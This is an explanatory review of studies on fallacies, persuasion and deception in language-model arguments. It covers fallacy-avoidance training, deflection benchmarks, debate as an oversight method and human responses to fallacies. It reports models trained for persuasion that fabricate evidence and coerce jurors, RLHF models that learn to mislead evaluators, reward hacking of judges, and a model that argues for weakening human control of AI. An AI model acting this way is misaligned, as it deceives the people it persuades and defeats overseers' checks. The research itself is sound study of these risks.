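### Training a model to avoid fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues suspected that models argue fallaciously because they don't understand what fallacies are. Based on that idea, the researchers developed a four-step training method called fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO).

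1. Train Llama-2 or Mistral on 1,968 arguments from an existing dataset, so that it learns the task.
2. Have ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each argument, which gives 7,872 pairs of a good and a bad argument. The mix of fallacies follows the LOGIC dataset, so 18 percent are hasty generalizations and only 2 percent are equivocations.
3. Train the model to prefer the good argument in each pair.
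4. During that training, also make the model identify which fallacy the bad argument commits.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has one part for step 3 and one for step 4:

L(FIPO) = L(CPO) + λ × L(CLF)

CPO stands for contrastive preference optimization, an existing method. For a single pair, its loss is

L(CPO) = −log σ(β log π(good) − β log π(bad)) − log π(good)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an argument, given the topic and stance. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the good argument becomes more probable relative to the bad one. The second term keeps the model writing text that resembles the good arguments.

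The part that Mouchel and colleagues added is a classification loss:

L(CLF) = −w₀ log P₀(good) − wₖ log Pₖ(bad)

A small classifier attached to the model takes the model's internal state at the end of each argument as input. P₀ is the probability it assigns to "not a fallacy" for the good argument, and Pₖ is the probability it assigns to the correct fallacy type *k* for the bad one. Each weight wₖ is that type's share of the training data, and w₀ equals the smallest of these shares, so common fallacies affect the loss more than rare ones. If the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5, a hasty generalization adds 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.12, to the loss, while an equivocation adds about 0.01.

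The constant λ sets the weight of the classification part, and the researchers chose 0.3. A higher value reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse in other ways.

On 400 new topics, FIPO lowered Llama-2's fallacy rate from 34.5 to 17 percent and Mistral's from 32.5 to 19.5 percent. The starting rates are for the models after step 1, not the untrained models in the table above. CPO without the classifier lowered the rates only to 28 and 30 percent. Human readers preferred FIPO's arguments to those of the step 1 Llama-2 in 46 percent of comparisons, preferred the step 1 model's in 23 percent, and called the rest ties.

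However, the improvement came entirely from hasty generalizations, the fallacy that the loss penalizes most. These fell from 27.5 to 7 percent of Llama-2's arguments, while all its other fallacies together rose from 7 to 10 percent. On 100 topics from another source, the debating site Debatepedia, the fallacy rate fell only from 58 to 45 percent. The same step 1 model had a fallacy rate of 34.5 percent on one set of topics and 58 percent on the other, so the rate depends on the topics as well as the model.

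It isn't clear that the FIPO training was worth the effort. A warning about fallacies in the prompt lowered the untrained models' fallacy rates to 21 and 18 percent, close to what FIPO achieved. The two tests used different numbers of topics, so the comparison is rough, but anyone running debates would presumably try the warning first.

### Small models arguing about a ship

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella et al., 2025) tested something closer to a discussion, in groups of about 140 agents, all copies of either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. The researchers gave each agent a starting view on the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no established answer for the models to rely on. Agents met in pairs. One stated its view, on a scale from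 "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," and argued for it, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Agents could shift their views by one step after each exchange.

When the starting views were evenly spread, almost half of the persuading agents' statements were labeled fallacies of relevance, in which the premises have no real bearing on the conclusion. Fallacies of credibility came next, at 24 to 30 percent for Llama, followed by appeals to emotion. Agents explaining their response to an argument also used circular reasoning, especially the Llama agents.

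"Almost half" may not be a fallacy rate. The labels came from a small classifier trained on LOGIC, which contains only fallacies, and the paper describes thirteen fallacy labels and none for a sound argument. If the classifier has no such label, it must label every statement a fallacy, and the figure means only that it assigned irrelevance most often. The credibility label is also broad, since the paper defines it as an appeal to "a form of ethics or authority," which covers good appeals as well as bad ones. Only 55 to 72 percent of the persuaders' statements in this scenario were unique, so a single bad argument could be counted many times.

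In the study by Mouchel and colleagues, GPT-4 found an irrelevant premise in only one of Mistral's 100 arguments. The classifier that Cau and colleagues used found irrelevance in nearly half of the statements from a Mistral model of the same size. A metaphysical puzzle may well invite more rambling than a question about factory farming, but a gap this large is probably due more to the two detectors than to the arguments.

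### What researchers have counted in newer models

No one seems to have published a fallacy rate for a 2026 model that was assigned a side but not told to use fallacies. Several recent studies report related counts.

The study closest to this question is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro talk to people about a public policy and try to win their support for it or turn them against it, with instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. Another model then searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, pressure to conform, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one cue appeared in 8.8 percent of replies. When the researchers instead instructed Gemini to use such cues, the figure rose to 30.3 percent.

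Each conversation had at least five replies. If every reply had an independent 8.8 percent chance of containing a cue, about 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations, but the per-reply rate still understates how often a person would encounter a cue in a conversation.

Some of these cues overlap with fallacies. Maligning people can be an ad hominem, and pressure to conform resembles an appeal to popularity. But the list leaves out circular reasoning, hasty generalization and false cause, which were the three most common fallacies in the older models, so the 8.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often Gemini committed them.

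*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested only how often models answer one attack on character with another. It gave five models 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character, and asked them to answer the attack as a debater. On average, the models attacked the opponent's character in return in 15 percent of replies, compared with 32 percent for the real candidates. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 3 percent, GPT-5.1 in 13 percent, Grok 4.1 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Pro in 24 percent. Telling the models to play the actual candidate raised the average only to 17 percent.

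Gajewska and colleagues do not generally regard these counterattacks as fallacies. A candidate's honesty is a good reason to vote for or against them, and the researchers criticize the models for attacking too seldom, which they attribute to safety training. Even if unfair counterattacks count as fallacies, at most 15 percent of these replies contained one, because some of the attacks were fair. The figure also comes from replies to a provocation, so it would be a poor estimate for a debate about rocks or reading comprehension.

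*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found a persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The models were not assigned a side, since the simulated users were asking for information or advice. The result also doesn't show how often models argue badly, because the list of forty techniques includes encouragement, compliments and citing evidence. The most common technique was the logical appeal, which presumably covers both careful proofs and circular arguments. It appeared in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing in 34.3 percent.

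When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models in their audit to be as persuasive as possible, logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent and framing rose by 18 points. Replies that encouraged users to think the matter over fell from about 21 to 3.7 percent. The models became more one-sided, but nobody measured whether their reasoning also became worse.

### How much does the instruction ask for?

Requested and unrequested fallacies can be hard to separate because debate prompts are rarely neutral. Carro and colleagues told debaters arguing about scientific and technological developments to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric," to treat winning as the primary objective and never to concede. That prompt doesn't request a fallacy, but a debater could reasonably treat a straw man as persuasive rhetoric. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, forbade deception. A fallacy rate from one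 set-up is therefore not a safe estimate for the other.

Whether a given model argues more crudely than people also depends on the kind of text it is writing. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) had three models write both propaganda and ordinary articles, and counted uses of six rhetorical techniques in each. In propaganda, all three models used loaded language and exaggeration more often than human writers did. In ordinary articles, they used most of the techniques less often than people did; the exceptions were appeals to fear and flag-waving.

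### Fallacies on request

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested how models respond to explicit requests to deflect from a claim. It covers three fallacies that people use to do this: whataboutism, ad hominem and red herring. Its 80 claims are divided equally between true statements, widely shared opinions, contested opinions and falsehoods. Kanke wrote 15 versions of the request. Most of them named and defined a fallacy, and they differed in the purpose they gave. Four models each answered every version five times per claim, producing 23,990 usable outputs. Two other models judged whether each output was a refusal and which fallacies it contained, without being told who had written it or why.

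| Model | Refused | Wrote a fallacy and named it | Wrote a fallacy with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about half the time, and when they complied, they often wrote a different fallacy from the one requested. Claude hardly ever produced a fallacy without comment. It usually named the fallacy in the same reply, and in about a quarter of its outputs it added disclaimers strong enough to undercut the argument.

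Under Kanke's rubric, a reply that labels its own red herring still contains a fallacy, but it would be useless in a debate. The last column therefore comes closer than the total to measuring how often a model supplied something that could be used to mislead a listener.

Whether a model refused depended far more on the wording of the request than on the claim. When Kanke averaged over models and requests, refusal rates for the 80 claims stayed between 19 and 30 percent, with averages of 27 percent for true claims and 25.5 percent for false ones. But on the same claims, GPT-5.5 went from never refusing to almost always refusing when the stated purpose changed from harmless to manipulative. Claude's refusals also rose, though less sharply, and DeepSeek's and Grok's barely changed. Under the harmless purpose, between 89 and 99 percent of each model's outputs named the fallacy they contained,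 so the models were not simply agreeing to deceive.

The wording of the request also affected which fallacy a model chose. When the request listed all three by name and let the model pick, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok favored ad hominem, while GPT-5.5 spread its choices fairly evenly. When the request named no fallacy and asked only for a way to avoid engaging with the claim, the models overwhelmingly produced red herrings. The share of fallacies without any label or disclaimer also rose, from 9 to 49 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 64 to 99 percent for Grok, while Claude refused more often.

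Kanke suggests that naming the fallacies makes a model treat them as separate categories, while a request that doesn't name them makes it simply change the subject. At least part of the shift has a simpler explanation. A model told not to engage with a claim will nearly always turn to something irrelevant or loosely related, so the instruction comes close to asking for a red herring without naming it. The two judging models also agreed least often on red herrings, at 84.5 percent of outputs.

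These percentages measure how often the models produced a fallacy when asked for a deflection, not how often their ordinary arguments contain one. There was no comparison condition in which the models just responded to the claim. The averages also depend on the mix of requests Kanke wrote. GPT-5.5 produced a fallacy in 48 percent of outputs overall, but its rate would have been around 90 percent or higher if all the requests had sounded harmless, and near zero if all had been openly manipulative. DeepSeek's rate of 99.6 percent shows that it can write these three fallacies and will do so when asked, but it could still argue soundly when nobody asks for one.

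Kanke acknowledges other limits of the benchmark. No person checked the judging models' labels, and each test was a single reply with no opponent to answer it. The ad hominem requests had to name an opponent, who was fictional, while most of the other requests named nobody. This may partly explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 were so reluctant to write ad hominems when asked directly.

### Does arguing against its own belief change a model's arguments?

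*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested this with 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. The researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer. The models then debated each other on both sides of the remaining 145 questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

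All four models won more often when they defended their own belief. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it preferred the ones against the model's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

The researchers call this a paradox and suggest an analogy with people, for whom lying takes effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that the analogy applies to AI. A simpler possible explanation for the first half of the puzzle is that the judge, Haiku, evidently had its own opinions. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same position on a given question 84.5 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If its opinions tend to match the debaters' (and language models often give similar answers to moral questions), a model that argues for its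 own belief is usually arguing for the judge's too, and would win more often even if its arguments were slightly worse.

Arguing against a belief does appear to change a model's arguments, but we can't say that it makes them more fallacious, because the study's main results include no fallacy count. More attacks on the opponent might mean more straw men or more good rebuttals. More evidence is an improvement only if the evidence is real, and GPT-5's task was to compare the arguments, not to check their facts.

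The study also found that models often chose their side to suit the judge. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's belief and asked which side it wanted, the models frequently switched to the judge's side. They rarely argued against their own belief without that description. Letting debaters choose their answers may therefore not keep them sincere, since they may pick the side that looks easier to argue to the judge.

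### The missing comparison between the true and the false side

No study seems to have published the difference in fallacy rate between debaters arguing for the correct answer and debaters arguing for the wrong one, which would be the most useful number for debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used questions without agreed answers, so it had no false side, and Mouchel and colleagues mostly used similar topics. DeflectBench does include true and false claims, and Claude refused outright more often when the claim was true (54 percent) than when it was contested (39 percent). In a few replies, Claude gave the truth of the claim as its reason for refusing. But a debater that refuses to argue loses the debate, and these refusal rates don't show how often Claude uses fallacies when it does argue.

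To compare fallacy rates in arguments for right and wrong answers, researchers would need annotators who don't know which answer is right, because those who know might be tempted to mark every argument for the wrong one as fallacious. The two sides' arguments would also need to be of similar length. If the true rates were 20 and 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 arguments per side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 20 and 25 percent, they would need about 1,100 per side, and more if the annotators made mistakes.

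A gap of that size would help a judge only a little. Suppose debaters with the wrong answer commit a fallacy in 30 percent of their arguments and debaters with the right answer in 20 percent. An undecided judge who spots a fallacy in one argument should multiply the odds that its author is wrong by 1.5, which raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent. If the two rates are equal, spotting a fallacy doesn't help the judge decide who is right.

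## Does rewarding a model for persuasion make its arguments worse?

Training that rewards a model for winning arguments changes the model itself, whereas a prompt telling it to win affects only one conversation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of responses that scored well more likely. If the reward is the change in a listener's belief, training reinforces whatever persuaded the listener, including straw men and invented evidence.

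Suppose a model tries to convince an undecided listener that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The real figures raise the listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and an invented survey raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. If the reward is the increase in probability, it is 0.2 for the real figures and 0.3 for the survey, so training pushes the model toward inventing surveys, even though the claim is true and a sound argument for it exists.

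In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a model for moving a listener toward the stance it was arguing for, whether or not that stance was correct. After training, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models. Their main measure was how far listeners moved, which doesn't show what kind of argument moved them.

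### Training a prosecutor on old criminal trials

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined the arguments themselves. They had models play the prosecutor in 1,221 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. The prosecutor is assigned to argue for conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence that the prosecutor can read but the juror cannot. Checking the prosecutor's argument against this list can show whether it invented something, which is much harder to establish in an open-ended argument about school uniforms.

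The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor argued for three rounds, and the juror reported a probability of guilt after each one. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn juror started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and kept 100 for testing. The reward was

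r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1 × f

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and *f* is a score for following the required format. The formula does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the prosecutor's claims appear in the evidence. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the formula has no term for honesty.

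Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both shifted it by 0.86. Since this juror started at 0.1, the trained prosecutors left it 96 percent sure of guilt on average. They also used over 25 percent more distinct "misaligned strategies" per game, which the researchers define as tactics that distort information or coerce the listener. Fabrications more than quadrupled, rising from about one per game to more than six against the stubborn juror.

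By the end of training, Qwen3-4B fabricated something in 73 percent of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The fabrication also carried over to two settings it was not trained on, in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advises a tired patient.

In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and pubs had no surveillance video in 1913. The juror had little reason to object because it had been told that the prosecutor might hide evidence but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Fabrication would probably work less well on a listener who had been warned about it or could check the evidence.

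### Did the reasoning get worse too?

Wei and colleagues had another model look for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Four of these distort information, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven are coercive and include making threats and telling the juror what probability to report. People who reviewed the model's labels for 30 games agreed with 95 percent of them, although they saw its answers before giving their own.

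Only a few of the 11 strategies overlap with informal fallacies. One covers shifting the burden of proof, which breaks van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules of discussion. Misdescribing the evidence resembles a straw man, but it distorts the record rather than an opponent's view. The labeling instructions deliberately left out bad inferences. If a prosecutor argued that an innocent man would not have fled, the labeling model was told not to count this as false information, however weak the inference. The 31 strategies the researchers classed as aligned also include some that can easily be fallacious, such as appealing to majority belief or fear.

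The study therefore shows that rewarding persuasion can greatly increase fabrication and coercion, but not whether it also increases fallacies. Fallacies can persuade too, so such training probably reinforces them, but nobody has counted them before and after it.

To find out which strategies paid, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, played with several different prompts. A simple correlation between using a strategy and convincing the juror would be misleading. If prosecutors mostly used logical appeals in cases with strong evidence, for example, logical appeals would look effective even if the evidence did all the work. The researchers therefore removed the average effects of the case and of the set-up, meaning the combination of prompt and model:

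adjusted correlation = corr(*x* − set-up effect − case effect, *y* − set-up effect − case effect)

For each game, *x* is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 if it didn't, and *y* is the juror's final probability of guilt. The effects are estimated separately for *x* and *y*.

Misdescribing evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's belief had some of the highest correlations with conviction. Logical appeals and anchoring (introducing a number early so that the listener judges later ones against it) were also positively correlated with conviction. So the prosecutors could earn the reward in respectable ways, but it didn't favor them. These are only correlations, and more forceful arguments might both contain more strategies and persuade better. "Logical appeal" also covers both good and bad reasoning, so the result doesn't show that *sound* arguments were rewarded.

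### Did the model know its claims were invented?

Wei and colleagues classify a fabrication as deception if the model recognizes that the evidence doesn't support it, and as hallucination if the model doesn't recognize this. To tell them apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims each from the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model from each point whether the claims were true. One version of the question gave the model only the case and the evidence. The other replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted and demanded a truthful answer.

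Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which suggests they were more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and all the models made more mistakes when questioned in the middle of the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications involved both deception and hallucination.

The test has two weaknesses. Every claim in it was false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would appear to have lost its ability to recognize fabrications. And a model that recognizes a fabrication when asked may not have checked the claim while writing it.

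### Which safeguards worked?

Telling the prosecutor which strategies it could and could not use helped only a little. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B. Also training the models to imitate 614 clean examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45 and 16 percent, respectively. But training the models for persuasion then removed most of the benefit. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and then used them in its argument.

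Training the models to detect fabrications did not help either. They became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. A model may understand a fault and still commit it if that earns a higher reward. This casts doubt on the premise of Mouchel and colleagues' fallacy-avoidance training, that models argue badly because they don't understand what a fallacy is.

Wei and colleagues got better results by changing the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game. With a stubborn juror the largest possible belief shift is 0.9, so three such strategies would cancel the reward for even a complete success. After 200 steps, the prosecutors with guidance in their prompts used 57 percent (Qwen3-4B) and 55 percent (Qwen3-8B) fewer misaligned strategies. With the GPT-5.4-mini examples as well, the reductions were 72 and 61 percent, and this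 combination gave the best balance between persuading the juror and avoiding misaligned strategies.

The penalty limited how much more persuasive the models became. Even with the best combination, belief shifts grew by only 31 and 49 percent, much less than under the original reward. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. One reason may be that it applied once per strategy, so inventing six facts drew the same penalty as inventing one.

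A reward can also target a listener's false beliefs directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the house-viewing and nutrition tests, measured how far a listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. Using this measure in training reduced deception by 77.6 percent compared with other instruction-tuned models. However, the measure requires someone who knows the truth, and Wei and colleagues' penalty requires someone who can see the full evidence. Researchers proposed debate for situations in which the judge doesn't know the truth and can't see all the evidence.

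### Rewarding approval can have the same effect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model more persuasive even when developers don't explicitly reward persuasion, because it can reward wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. They trained the models on rewards that imitated human judgment, then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after training. The reading-comprehension model argued for an answer it had chosen itself, not an assigned position. Evaluators had three minutes to check its answer against the text, while those evaluating programs had ten minutes and could run them.

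| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

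Wen and colleagues also read the arguments for wrong answers. Before training, these often contradicted themselves or contained causal fallacies that evaluators noticed. After training, they were more consistent, their fabricated evidence was more convincing and their causal fallacies were subtler. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an effect on fallacies, but it reports examples rather than counts, so the training may have made fallacies harder to notice without making them more common.

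Training on persuasive arguments can also make a model start persuading without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), Chang, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 persuasive arguments on harmless topics, after removing all the deliberately deceptive ones. They then had simulated users express doubt about various claims, without telling the model to persuade anyone. The share of conversations in which it argued for a conspiracy theory rose from 23 to 59 percent, and the share for claims in favor of weakening human control of AI rose from 25 to 33 percent.

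Chang and colleagues trained the model by imitation and gave it no reward for changing minds, so the mechanism differs from the one in the courtroom study. They also counted attempts to persuade, rather than successes or fallacies. But the result shows that removing deceptive arguments from the training data doesn't ensure a model will argue only for reasonable claims.

### Does an opponent change the incentive?

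All of these models argued unopposed. In debate, the reward still depends only on what the judge believes, but an opponent can make a bad argument backfire. Suppose a fallacy raises the judge's probability that the debater is right by 0.2 if nobody exposes it and lowers it by 0.3 if the opponent does. If the opponent exposes it half the time, the debater loses 0.05 on average, and training should discourage the fallacy. Training should encourage it if the opponent exposes it only a fifth of the time, because the debater then gains 0.10 on average. The break-even exposure rate with these numbers is 40 percent.

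*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to improve a judge's accuracy by training models to debate. An attempt in 2023 had found no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of task as Michael and colleagues, in which debaters defend assigned answers about a story that the judge can't read. A small Llama model debated a copy of itself and was rewarded according to how confident a version of GPT-4 was in its answer at the end. The researchers also trained a consultant, which received the same kind of reward but had no opponent.

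Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training the consultant made no clear difference. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, although this change was barely significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from the first. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a judge not used in training, which suggests they learned generally useful ways of arguing and not just one judge's preferences.

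The opponent's rebuttals seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in debate. The judge was also as accurate in one-round debates, where debaters couldn't reply to each other, as in two-round debates. The benefit of debate seems to have come mostly from seeing evidence for both answers. This is encouraging for debate, but it doesn't show that debaters learned to expose each other's fallacies.

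In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was correct. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model first wrote a critique of it. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. The critic received the rest, so it gained when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

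Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so it was learning to satisfy the judge rather than to solve the problems. With a critic, accuracy rose and stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 percent, than without one, at 72.6 percent. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Debate training was also slower and more complicated to run.

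The critics themselves did not become reliable. In early tests they won nearly every game, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words to keep the contest balanced. Debaters still learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses to varying degrees, especially when the researchers made the judge weaker. The word limit may also leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players.

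As in the courtroom study, the reward affected the models' behavior more than the instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. By late in training, these critics rarely conceded and behaved like critics told simply to argue against the solver. The solver also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

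Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of a concurrent project, which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that project, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, so the model had little left to learn about solving or criticizing them. If so, training improves arguments only while a model can still win effectively by getting better at the task. That explanation is plausible, but the projects also used different models, and nobody has tested it separately.

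Guan and Hou (2026) report a less encouraging result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained a version of debate in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. This should in theory favor honest provers, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and not just model size. But both models had only 1 billion parameters, so the experiment can't rule out that they were too weak to play the game well.

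Learning to win with good arguments may be difficult even for a capable critic. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, although it had no incentive to mislead. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn which arguments worked, or too hard to change.

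## Do fallacious AI arguments persuade people when nobody answers them?

Rewarding a model for persuasion teaches it to use fallacies only if fallacies work on its listeners. A few studies have tested this directly by showing people fallacious arguments and asking how logical or convincing they are. Most research on AI persuasion instead measures how far a model can shift people's beliefs, sometimes toward something false, without recording which of its arguments were fallacious. People tend to rate short, obvious fallacies poorly, yet models can persuade many of them to believe false claims. Either fallacies are harder to notice in a real conversation, or much of the persuasion comes from something other than fallacies.

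### Adding emotion to a fallacy

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional language hides bad reasoning. They took 200 short arguments from LOGIC, a dataset of fallacies mostly from quiz websites, with 40 examples each of hasty generalization, false cause, circular reasoning, ad hominem and appeal to popularity. Four models then wrote 800 emotional versions and were told not to change the reasoning. A model might add an anecdote, invite the reader to picture a scene, or use more loaded words, such as changing "don't like" to "hate" in an argument about K-pop.

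Three readers labeled each argument with a fallacy or "none" and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. They called about 91 percent of the original arguments fallacious, compared with 86 percent of the emotional versions. Their F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.56 on the originals to about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 percent.

Emotion made the fallacies harder to identify, but it barely made the arguments more convincing, with a rise of 0.04 standard deviations. Readers gave the lowest possible score 59 percent of the time, and the average score was 1.67.

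Some of the drop in detection may not be real. In a first trial of the rewriting, the models kept the original reasoning in only 89 percent of cases. The researchers then dropped the technique that most often changed it and kept only the best models, but if a rewrite still changed the fallacy, a reader who judged it correctly would be counted as wrong. The set also contained no sound arguments, so the study can't show whether emotion made readers worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to call anything fallacious.

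Readers found arguments much more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people treat a fallacy as a flaw in persuasion, but readers who already agree with a claim may also look less hard for flaws. They also found that readers who felt fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies than readers who felt enjoyment. This is also a correlation, because readers' feelings weren't randomly assigned and often didn't match the emotion the argument was meant to evoke.

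### Does it matter who seems to have written the argument?

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the stated author had a much larger effect. The researchers gave 505 US adults a brief introduction to fallacies and asked each to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about the author.

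| Stated author | Average logic rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| A person | 3.35 |
| A person with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to them. Readers who saw no label rated these sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, but the gap was only about 0.5 points among readers who thought a person was the author. The AI label gave nearly the same result as no label, so the effect comes from extra credit for human authors rather than a penalty for AI. Readers in the two groups that credited a person first also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the researchers' explanation that they relied on the label and examined the reasoning less.

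Nahar and colleagues had three models rate the same comments under the same labels, and the labels hardly changed their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.2 points above fallacious ones, and the gap was 0.7 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was larger among people who saw no label, which suggests that the models were no better than those people at recognizing bad reasoning. However, people and models may use a five-point scale differently.

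A judge in an oversight setting would normally know that the arguer is an AI, so this extra credit would matter more when a model poses as a person online. Neither experiment measured whether readers changed their minds, and someone can rate an argument's logic two out of five and still move slightly toward its conclusion.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how people's belief in a conspiracy theory changed after they chatted with a model about it. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants sent it four or five messages on average, then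 rated their confidence again. An automated fact-checker classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

In three of the studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, the researchers removed that permission and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false.

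| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
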